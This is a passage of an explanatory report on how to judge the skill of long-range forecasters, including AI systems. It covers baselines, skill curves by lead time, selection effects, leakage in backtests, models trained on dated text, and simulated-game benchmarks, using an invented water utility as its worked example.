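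The long-run average is often a poor baseline. If the data have a trend, anyone can extend it, so a forecaster shouldn't get credit for doing so. Siegert compared forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009 with two baselines. The forecasts' resolution, measured with CRPS, was 0.079 degrees against the long-run average and 0.043 against a simple formula that used the previous summer's temperature, so nearly half of the apparent resolution came from the warming trend. The invented utility's 20% comes from past decades. If the comparable regions have been drying out, a straight line through their records might already give 27%, and the AI system's 30% would add very little.

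## How skill changes with lead time

The managers of the invented utility can't wait ten years to learn how good their AI system is at ten-year forecasts, but they can score its forecasts for next summer quite soon. If they also score it at three and five years, they can draw a *skill curve*, which plots the system's advantage over the baseline against lead time. Skill here is the share of the baseline's Brier score that the forecaster removes:

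$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{baseline's Brier score}}$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who only matches the baseline has 0%, and one who does worse has negative skill. To draw the curve, the managers sort the forecasts into bands by lead time, calculate the baseline's score separately for each band and put an error bar on each result.

Suppose the invented system forecasts whether each of 400 independent regions will have a hosepipe ban in the summer one, three, five and ten years ahead. At each lead time it splits the regions into a safer half and a riskier half, and it is perfectly calibrated. The regions are slowly drying out, so bans become more common.

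| Lead time | Base rate | Forecasts for the two halves | Base-rate Brier score | System's Brier score | Skill (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 5% and 35% | 0.160 | 0.138 | 14% (7% to 21%) |
| 3 years | 22% | 12% and 32% | 0.172 | 0.162 | 6% (1% to 10%) |
| 5 years | 25% | 19% and 31% | 0.188 | 0.184 | 2% (−1% to 5%) |
| 10 years | 30% | 27% and 33% | 0.210 | 0.209 | 0.4% (−1% to 2%) |

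At five years the range includes zero, so the managers can no longer tell whether the system predicts better than the base rate. The system still has some skill, since it separates regions with a 19% risk from regions with a 31% risk, but the managers would need about 1,600 independent regions for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. At ten years they would need about 7,300.

The baseline has to come from the same band because the base rate changes with lead time. If the managers compared the ten-year score of 0.209 with the one-year baseline of 0.160, they would get a skill of −31% and conclude that the system had become harmful, when bans had only become more common.

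The same mistake can make a system look better at long range. Naik and Ortega-Martorell (2026), in *Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank*, predicted which of 246,286 people would develop high blood pressure. Their best models' average precision, which measures how well a model ranks future patients above other people, rose from 0.04 for the next two years to 0.22 for the next ten. But a random ranking's average precision equals the share of people who develop high blood pressure, and that share is larger over ten years than over two. A measure that doesn't depend on that share stayed between about 0.75 and 0.79 throughout.

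*Morpheus-2.0* (2026), which compares models that forecast numerical series, divides each model's error by the error of a naive seasonal method over the same range of lead times. Each system needs its own curve of skill against lead time, because the model that is most accurate at short lead times in that comparison falls behind others at long ones.

### Losing resolution or losing calibration

The invented system's curve falls only because the system gets worse at separating the regions as lead time grows. Its forecasts move towards the base rate to match. Its resolution shrinks from 0.0225 at one year to 0.0009 at ten, while its reliability term stays at zero.

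Another system might have just as much information but still forecast 5% and 35% at ten years, when the true rates are 27% and 33%. Its resolution is also 0.0009, but its reliability term is 0.024 and its skill is −11%. A manager who acts on the calibrated system's ten-year forecasts does about as well as one who uses the base rate, while one who acts on the overconfident system's forecasts will leave half the regions badly unprepared. The managers should therefore plot resolution and reliability separately, because a single skill figure doesn't show which of the two is getting worse.

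Real systems can lose calibration gradually. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) tests a model that predicts a patient's next state, then uses that prediction to predict the following one. The researchers fitted a calibration correction once and applied it unchanged at every step. Calibration error generally grew with distance from the last real observation, although predicted and observed frequencies stayed broadly in line. A correction that works for next year's forecasts may therefore be slightly wrong for the year after, and the size of the error by year ten is unknown.

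### The selection trap

Skill curves are harder to draw from questions that people chose for themselves. Suppose the invented utility's staff ask their system every month whether the reservoir will end the month above its usual level, and once a year whether the dam will fail within ten years. The monthly question is close to a coin toss, so even a good forecaster will score near 0.25. The dam will almost certainly stand, so anyone who says so will score near zero. The system therefore appears to forecast far better at ten years than at one month, because the ten-year question is easier.

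*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous researcher niplav, analysed about 48,000 forecasts from the public forecasting site Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions, with lead times from a day to ten years. When niplav put all the forecasts together, lead time had almost no correlation with Brier score (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Questions that stayed open for longer got slightly more accurate forecasts on average, though on Metaculus the difference could easily be chance. But when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the ones people made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites.

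Only the comparison within questions holds difficulty constant. The other comparisons mix the effect of lead time with the effect of which questions people choose to ask. A trend that appears within every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than chance. One type of curve gave 18 years for PredictionBook and 3.6 years for Metaculus when fitted to all the forecasts, while another gave 75 days and one day. Fitted question by question, the average came out anywhere from 4.42 years to more than 10²⁰ years. Such figures depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

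The research organisation Rethink Priorities extended this work with 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts and also looked at calibration. The last two columns of the table give the corrected values for forecasts of 50% and 80%, based on a straight line fitted at each lead time.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Brier score | "50%" becomes | "80%" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 45% | 74% |
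| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 35% | 62% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 36% | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 32% | 58% |

As lead time grows, the Brier score improves but the forecasts need more correction. At long range, people expected many more events than occurred. Probabilities that are too high count as overconfidence above 50% and underconfidence below it, so the errors partly cancelled in the summary figure for overconfidence. Its fall from 10.4% to 8.2% therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were better calibrated.

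These lines can't simply be used to correct anyone's ten-year forecasts. When Rethink Priorities tried them on the other half of the data, they didn't produce good calibration beyond one year, and the line for the longest lead times turns any forecast under about 13% into a negative probability. On 798 Metaculus questions, the crowd's Brier score got worse with lead time, from 0.151 to 0.169. The crowd was underconfident overall, but there too, events happened less often than the longer-range forecasts implied.

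PredictionBook's forecasters may have been less skilled on long-range questions even though they scored better on them. If 40% of the short-range questions and 20% of the long-range ones had ended in "yes", the base-rate forecast would have scored 0.24 and 0.16 respectively. The forecasters' skill relative to that forecast would then have dropped from about a third to an eighth.

Part of the apparent exaggeration may arise because both analyses measure lead time up to the day the question settled. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a region will have a shortage within ten years. If the shortage comes in year three, the forecast goes into the three-year band, and only forecasts for regions without a shortage reach the ten-year band. The longest band therefore fills with "no" answers, so even a calibrated forecaster will seem to have expected too many events. The invented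 utility can avoid this by sorting forecasts by the deadline in the question, which everyone knows on the day of the forecast.

Tests of AI systems can have the same problem. *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026), which has language models predict diseases from six months to ten years ahead, notes that one of its tasks scores a different group of people at each lead time, so its results don't follow the same group across lead times.

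A more serious problem arises when researchers choose questions by how they turned out. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on forecasting the returns of large US companies from one to 126 trading days ahead. The main test kept only cases in which the evidence at the time supported the price move that followed. Of 412 candidate cases from March to June 2026, 130 passed. The best model scored 54 out of 100 on those 130 and 35 on all 412. Another model, GLM-5.3, scored higher on forecasts at least 21 trading days ahead (57) than on forecasts up to ten days ahead (49). This is weak evidence that it forecasts better at longer range, because the screening may have removed more of the hard cases there.

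To avoid this problem, the forecaster should answer the same set of questions at every lead time. The hypothetical utility could choose its regions in advance, fix one definition of a ban, and ask about the summers one, three, five and ten years ahead.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Weather is the best-known case in which physics limits how far ahead forecasts can have skill. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring its current state grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose, for simplicity, that errors double every two days and start at a thousandth of the size that would ruin a forecast. They reach that size after about ten doublings, so the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely would add only two days, and a 40-day forecast would need measurements about a thousand times as precise.

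Forecasts of a particular day's weather have little skill after about two weeks. AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and the best now match or beat conventional models over the first ten days or so. But even a better model has to start from imperfect measurements, so it removes only the errors that the model itself causes.

This limit applies to the weather on a given day, such as whether it will rain on 14 July 2036. Broader patterns are still predictable that far ahead, such as July being warmer than January. The invented utility's question is somewhere between these in difficulty, because a shortage depends on rainfall over whole seasons and on population and leakage, which change slowly.

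Slow change also gave political forecasters a chance of predicting well in the longest test so far. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. In 1997, another 34 did the same for a similar list and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers counted people as specialists if the topic was a large part of their work, which gave 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists.

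| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** share that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Base-rate Brier score | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Borders:** share that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Base-rate Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

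The nuclear specialists had a skill of about 67% at ten years and 50% at 25, against 33% and 20% for the others. At five years, hardly anything had happened, and the rounded scores are too coarse to give a useful figure. On borders, everyone's skill fell from about 36% at ten years to 12% at 25, and specialists did no better than the rest. The baseline was demanding because it used the actual frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

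Forecasts on the two topics went wrong in different ways at 25 years. The nuclear specialists still separated the cases very well, giving an average of 72% to countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to the rest. But their forecasts were about four percentage points too high on average, and the published averages and spreads imply that roughly two thirds of their error came from countries that never tested. At ten years, about two thirds had come from countries that did. The border specialists separated the cases less well at 25 years than at ten. Their average for borders that changed was 37% at both lead times, but their average for borders that did not change rose from 6% to 14%.

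Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the science behind building a bomb is much better developed than the science of secession. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The forecasters had only about a minute per country and a scale that went up in steps of ten points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The team also chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the period turned out to be calm. A sceptic could say that any newspaper reader would have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that specialists still did better when only the countries that tested a bomb counted as hard cases. That reply is weak on its own, since scoring only the events that happened rewards anyone who gives high numbers. But the specialists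 also raised fewer false alarms. When they put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

A more basic limitation is that the nuclear results rest on three countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all five changes in the 25-year data, with Pakistan and North Korea counted in both years. The test that found a significant advantage for specialists (p < 0.001) treated 126 combinations of country, year and lead time as separate cases. The p-value understates the uncertainty because the same country could appear up to six times.

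One event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better on that question, but a single use would have put the others ahead on it.

Tetlock and colleagues extended their curves to 50 and 100 years and estimated that border forecasts would become no better than always answering 50% just after year 50. That would be too late for the utility to stop trusting a forecaster. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, while the base rate for borders at 25 years scored 0.17, so a forecaster can lose all skill over the base rate long before the score reaches 0.25.

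### An AI system with long-range outcomes

Unlike water planning, medicine can give AI forecasters decades of records on hundreds of thousands of people, who mostly fall ill independently of one another. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its design resembles that of the GPT language models, but it takes diagnoses as input instead of words. Given a person's medical history, sex, weight, smoking and drinking, it predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate the rest of the person's life.

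The main measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to someone who will get the disease than to someone who won't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Shmatko and colleagues compared people of the same sex and similar age, so that the higher rate of illness among older people wouldn't inflate the score. The average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions made ten years before the diagnosis. The model's margin over guessing therefore fell by about a quarter, from 0.26 to 0.20.

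The model's simulations lost more of their advantage over time. The researchers gave the model people's records up to the age of 60 and compared its simulations with what happened. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and after 20 years less than 14% were. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time. The person's medical history therefore added four or five percentage points of accuracy in the first year and less than two after 20 years.

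Neither measure tests calibration. A model that doubled everyone's risk would have the same AUC. Shmatko and colleagues checked calibration within five-year age groups and found that predicted rates closely matched observed ones. Their simulations from age 60 also reproduced how common each disease was at ages 70 to 75. These are good signs, but a forecaster who gave everyone the average rate for their age would pass both checks. The checks don't show whether, among people the model gives a 30% risk of a disease ten years ahead, about 30% get it.

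The ten-year results also come from an easier task than a real ten-year forecast. The researchers tested the model on people whose records were not in its training data, but that data included other people's records up to the middle of 2020. So when it predicted a diagnosis in 2018 from someone's history up to 2008, it had already learned how disease and diagnosis changed over those ten years. The researchers also tested it on diagnoses from after the training period, between July 2021 and July 2022, with a gap of only one year, and its average AUC was 0.69. On Danish records the figure was 0.67. The invented utility has no records from other regions for the next ten years to train its system on, so it can't expect the system's skill to fall as gently as Delphi-2M's.

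### How little evidence long lead times yield

Suppose the invented utility has 30 years of records and its managers want to know how well a method forecasts ten years ahead. The records contain only three ten-year periods that don't overlap. The managers could start a new period every year and get 21, but neighbouring periods would share nine of their ten years, so the managers would learn little more from the 21 periods than from the three.

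Adding more questions helps less than one would expect, because long-range forecasts tend to fail together. Rethink Priorities gives the example of forecasts made in 2015, many of which the pandemic would have upset whatever their topic. If every pair of $n$ questions has the same correlation $\rho$ between their results, the average over all of them is only as precise as the average over this many independent questions:

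$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 200 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent questions is 200 / 20.9, or about ten. With 2,000 questions it is still just under ten, because the formula can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is ten here. Beyond the first few dozen questions, writing more of the same kind adds little information.

Correlation between regions makes the error bars much wider. The invented forecaster B's advantage of 0.01 over the base rate had a standard error of about 0.008 over 100 independent regions. If the regions' results have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 regions give only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.026. B's true advantage could then be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.06. Detecting that advantage reliably takes 470 independent regions, and no number of regions with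 this correlation could give as much information.

The utility needs questions on which forecasts can fail for different reasons. It may learn more from ten regions on different continents than from a hundred in one river basin. When it calculates error bars, it should also count each drought or decade, rather than each region, as a single case. With three decades of data, those error bars will be so wide that the ten-year point on the skill curve is close to a guess.

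Averaging many people's forecasts can make them more accurate, but it doesn't remove this problem, and it can't cancel an error that everyone shares. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, averaging helped most at 25 years, probably because much of the disagreement at that range was noise.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

If forecasting skill is so hard to measure ten years ahead, the managers might assume that a forecaster who does well at short range will also do well at long range. Forecasts of AI progress offer a test of this assumption, because people with excellent short-range records made them and many can now be checked against what happened.

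Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
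|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four outcomes, so the four misses are little more evidence than one would be.

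Over all the settled questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so these results don't show that specialists are better judges of the future either. On climate technology the specialists again expected faster change than the superforecasters, but this time they were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Individual forecasters from both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't beat the trend rule.

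More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In a March 2025 article, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, which many readers called hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked the forecasts in that article and a set made in August 2025. One of the August forecasts was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems until about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved a Millennium Problem.

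Long-range forecasts of AI progress can become obsolete almost immediately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median specialist expected AI to score 33% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They were further off on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Todd adds that most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

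Forecasts made one year ahead look better than those made three or more years ahead, but lead time may not explain the whole gap. The forecasters and benchmarks also differed, which is another case of the selection trap. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, lower than the Epoch group's 40% for a year earlier, so some of the difference comes from who was forecasting.

Todd's account of the mistakes is more useful for deciding when to trust an extrapolation. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The choice of trend hardly matters over a few months, when both give similar answers, but it determines the forecast over several years. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record on questions that resolve within months without ever having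 to identify the right trend.

The invented utility's system could fail in the same way. If demand for water had just started to grow faster, forecasts for next summer would look good whether or not the system projected that the faster growth would continue. The utility's managers should identify which assumptions barely affect the one-year forecasts but greatly affect the ten-year ones, and should not treat the short-range record as evidence about them.

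The record within a single topic is more encouraging. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were more accurate than the others at both five and 25 years. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Listening to the most accurate forecasters therefore wouldn't have given a different answer, though this doesn't show that they are wrong about 2100. The tournament's next batch of questions settles in 2030, when the Institute plans to check how accuracy at about three years relates to accuracy at about eight.

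## Testing on past questions and in simulated worlds

The managers of the invented utility can avoid a ten-year wait by testing their AI system on a period that has already ended. They could tell the system that the date is January 2016, ask which of several hundred regions will have a hosepipe ban by the end of 2025, and score the answers the same afternoon. This is called a *backtest*. Human experts can't take such a test fairly because they remember what happened, and an AI system may have the same problem. If its training text included news of a region's ban in 2022, it may recall the ban instead of predicting it.

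*Leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen, some of them easy to miss.

### How the future gets into a backtest

Developers publish a *knowledge cut-off* for each model, the date on which its training text supposedly ends, but this is only a guideline. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cut-off as October 2023 and answered that it was unaware of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the meeting's correct date, 15 November, which the press first reported on 8 November. This may have been a guess, since a November visit was already under discussion in October. A model's hidden instructions can also reveal later events. Those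 for Anthropic's Claude reportedly included the name of the president inaugurated in January 2025, although its training text ended in November 2024.

Search tools can also reveal what happened later. Many search engines let users exclude pages after a certain date, but a page's content can change while its stated date stays the same. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine determines which old pages appear first. Searching for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 brings up the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. For the invented utility, a search limited to 2015 might rank pages about a certain reservoir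 first because it ran dry in 2022.

Official figures have the same weakness. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest that starts in 2016 should use the population and rainfall figures that agencies had published by then.

Sometimes the fact that a question has already settled reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. It must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be certain until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used data set had settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. This is a particular danger for long-range questions. If the utility's managers collected ten-year shortage questions from 2020 that have already settled,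 every answer would be "yes". They should use only questions to which either answer could be certain by now, so a ten-year backtest can't start later than 2016.

Questions that people write afterwards have a related fault, because researchers often generate them from news reports, which cover what happened. One data set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this data set and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The utility should therefore take its regions from a list that existed in 2016, because a list based on later drought coverage would mostly contain regions that had droughts.

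A backtest without any leakage can still rank the wrong forecaster first, because each period happened only one way. Suppose, adapting an example from Paleka and colleagues, that the coming decade is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that two thirds of regions have a shortage in a dry decade but only one third in a wet one. An honest forecaster says 50% for every region and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A forecaster who bets on a dry decade and says 67% scores 0.22 if it is dry and 0.33 if it is wet. The honest forecaster has the better score on average (0.25 against 0.28) but never comes first if others have bet on each outcome. A manager who tests twenty systems on 2016–2025 and buys the best one may therefore get a system that bet on one outcome and was lucky. Testing from several start dates, with periods that don't overlap, makes this less likely.

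The safest backtest uses only questions that settled after the model's training ended. Paleka and colleagues point out that the window for such questions is shrinking, because developers now train on more recent text and replace their models sooner. A shorter window leaves fewer questions and allows only short lead times, and the window could disappear if developers start updating their models continuously. A ten-year backtest of this kind would need a model whose training text stopped by early 2016, which rules out every system the utility might use.

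### Freezing what a model can look up

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) stops later information from leaking through search by giving models a fixed library of 18.3 million posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between January 2024 and January 2026. Each has an exact timestamp, and the database returns nothing written after the chosen moment, whatever the model searches for. A text model from 2025 ranks the results, so later information may still leak, more subtly, through the ranking for earlier questions.

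The researchers tested nine freely available models on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, about half of which had ended in "yes". Access to the library improved the Brier score of eight of the nine. The largest improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. Reading Reddit made forecasts worse where it contained only speculation.

These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues kept only questions on which Reddit already had strong evidence, and the AI judge that rated the evidence had access to the correct answer. They also set the forecast date to the day before each market closed, so we learn about reading the latest news and very little about ten-year forecasting.

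Freezing the library doesn't change what a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing models older than the questions. The utility could build a library of reports from before 2016, but any current model that read them would already know about the following ten years from its training.

### Models whose training stops in the past

The thorough fix is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, did this for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the models on dated text and then on example conversations, after using GPT-4.1 to remove any conversation that mentioned something from 2000 or later. To check for leaks, they asked each model to complete a list of US presidents. None named the right president for an election after its cut-off.

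The drawback is a much weaker model. Each dated model was trained on 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a small chat model from 2024 with a similar number of parameters was trained on 2.2 trillion. An automatic judge rated the dated models' answers above that chat model's only 13% to 17% of the time.

Next, He and colleagues used the models to trade shares on company news. Trades based on the dated models had a Sharpe ratio (return divided by its volatility) of 0.95, against 1.76 for a modern model. They conclude that at least 54% of the modern model's apparent ability to predict returns is real. The other 46% could come from leakage or from the modern model being better at reading news.

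In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these explanations by training twelve models that differ only in their training cut-offs, which range from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which took around 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip. The models rated 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When the rating came from a model whose training data ended the year before the headline, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The difference was 0.330 percentage points for the 2024 model, whose training data may have included what happened after each headline.

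Most of the predictive power therefore remained without leakage. But the differences between the 2024 model's ratings and the earlier model's also predicted returns, by 0.264 percentage points for a typical difference. An outside investor couldn't have earned that part, because it depends on text that hadn't been written yet.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went back much further. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books. The team had to remove text that libraries had added to the books later, such as stamps and catalogue numbers. Another group's model, with a cut-off of 1930, could still name the president of 1936.

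Luo and colleagues measured how well their model predicted the wording of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1913, while a modern model's stayed fairly steady. Luo's model also answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 77% for a modern model with fewer parameters. Some of that gap comes from the questions' modern language and content.

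If a dated model forecasts well, text from the time contained at least that much information about the outcome. A frontier system, with far more training and better reasoning, should be able to extract more, which is why He and colleagues call their result a conservative lower bound. For the utility, it is a lower bound at best. A dated model with no skill may have failed to understand the question, so its failure doesn't show whether the outcome was predictable. The argument also assumes that more capable models forecast at least as well as weaker ones, which may not hold at long range.

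None of these tests of dated models measured ten-year forecasts, but the models make such a test possible. The invented utility could give its questions for 2016–2025 to both its own system and the DatedGPT model whose training data ends in 2015. The dated model's score would probably be too pessimistic and the current system's too optimistic, so a small gap between them would be quite informative.

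### Checking whether a model remembers

If the utility still wants to backtest its current system, it should find out how much the system has memorized about the past questions. Instructing the system to ignore that information isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites earlier work in which models told to ignore what they had learned were still far from truly ignorant of it.

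In their November 2026 audit, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. One of He and colleagues' models, with a training cut-off of 2011, scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the years after its cut-off, although it couldn't have known the answers for those years. Growth tends to be high or low for years at a time, so a general leaning towards "above" or "below" for certain periods can look like memory.

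The fair comparison is therefore with a model that can't know the outcomes, on the same questions. Arunkumar and colleagues used a series of dated models and gave each question to one trained only on earlier text. The series scored 0.48, and six of seven modern models did significantly better, which is good evidence that the modern models remembered which years had strong growth. There were too few quarters to tell whether they remembered individual quarters.

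Other checks worked less well. Some researchers judge whether a text was in a model's training data by how well the model predicts its words. On Federal Reserve documents, that method mostly separated old documents from new ones, and statements from minutes. Comparing forecast accuracy with and without possible leakage was also inconclusive. The estimated advantage from leakage was a few percent of the forecast error, but the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was about 9% to 13%. Finding no difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

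The invented utility could run the same audit by giving its system only a region's name and a year and asking whether there was a ban. If the system does much better than a dated model on the same list, its backtest scores come partly from remembering outcomes.

### Forecasting a game nobody has played

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, because a model can't have read the outcome of a game that hasn't been played yet. The computer runs all five civilizations, which build cities, collect taxes, develop technology and fight wars.

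The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and write a report on it. The report lists each civilization's money, cities, population, technology and army, with figures for every fifth turn so far and a log of events. In one game, the Komi have 19 cities and two of their rivals have none. The forecaster reads the report and answers questions about later turns, and then the computer continues the game. The questions are resolved every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. Many come in pairs, such as how many cities the Komi will have at turn 240 and whether they will have more than 25. The June 2026 version had 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones from 11 games.

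Lee and colleagues also asked about turn 60 itself, to check that the models could read the reports. The nine models they examined most closely made almost no mistakes on those questions, so their errors about later turns came from forecasting rather than from misreading the reports. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Their error on the numerical questions, measured with CRPS, was almost five times as large at turn 270 as at turn 90.

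### When more capable models forecast worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used the game to test whether more capable models are better long-range forecasters. It ranked 28 models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared that ranking with the models' forecasting scores. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

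On the numerical questions, the correlation between model capability and forecast quality was +0.67 at turn 90 but −0.42 at turn 270, so by the end of the game more capable models tended to give worse forecasts. The 95% interval for the second figure, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to do better (+0.45, with 27 models).

The two results could conflict because the questions differed. To check this, Merrill and colleagues turned the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts by calculating the chance each gave to an above-median outcome. For the four quantities that often fell during a game, the same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with CRPS. Most public tests of AI forecasters, including ForecastBench, use yes-or-no questions, so they would not detect this problem.

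More capable models detected rapid growth sooner and raised their 90% quantile (the value they gave the outcome only a 10% chance of exceeding) to allow for more growth. Their 10% quantile hardly differed from that of weaker models. When growth collapsed, the high 90% quantile made their scores much worse.

Suppose an industry in the invented utility's region uses 10 million litres of water a day, and its use has been doubling every two years. If that continued, it would use 320 million litres a day in ten years. Forecaster F sets the 90% quantile at 40 million and forecaster G sets it at 320 million. CRPS works like an average of penalties over all the quantiles. At the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.1 for every million litres the outcome falls below the forecaster's value and 0.9 for every million litres it rises above that value.

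| Use in ten years | F's penalty (40 million) | G's penalty (320 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops at 20 million | 2 | 30 |
| Growth continues to 320 million | 252 | 0 |

G's high upper end is the better figure if growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing, but it is a mistake if growth almost never continues. A yes-or-no question may not reveal the difference between F's and G's forecasts. If the managers asked only whether use would exceed 15 million litres, F and G could both say 90% and get the same Brier score.

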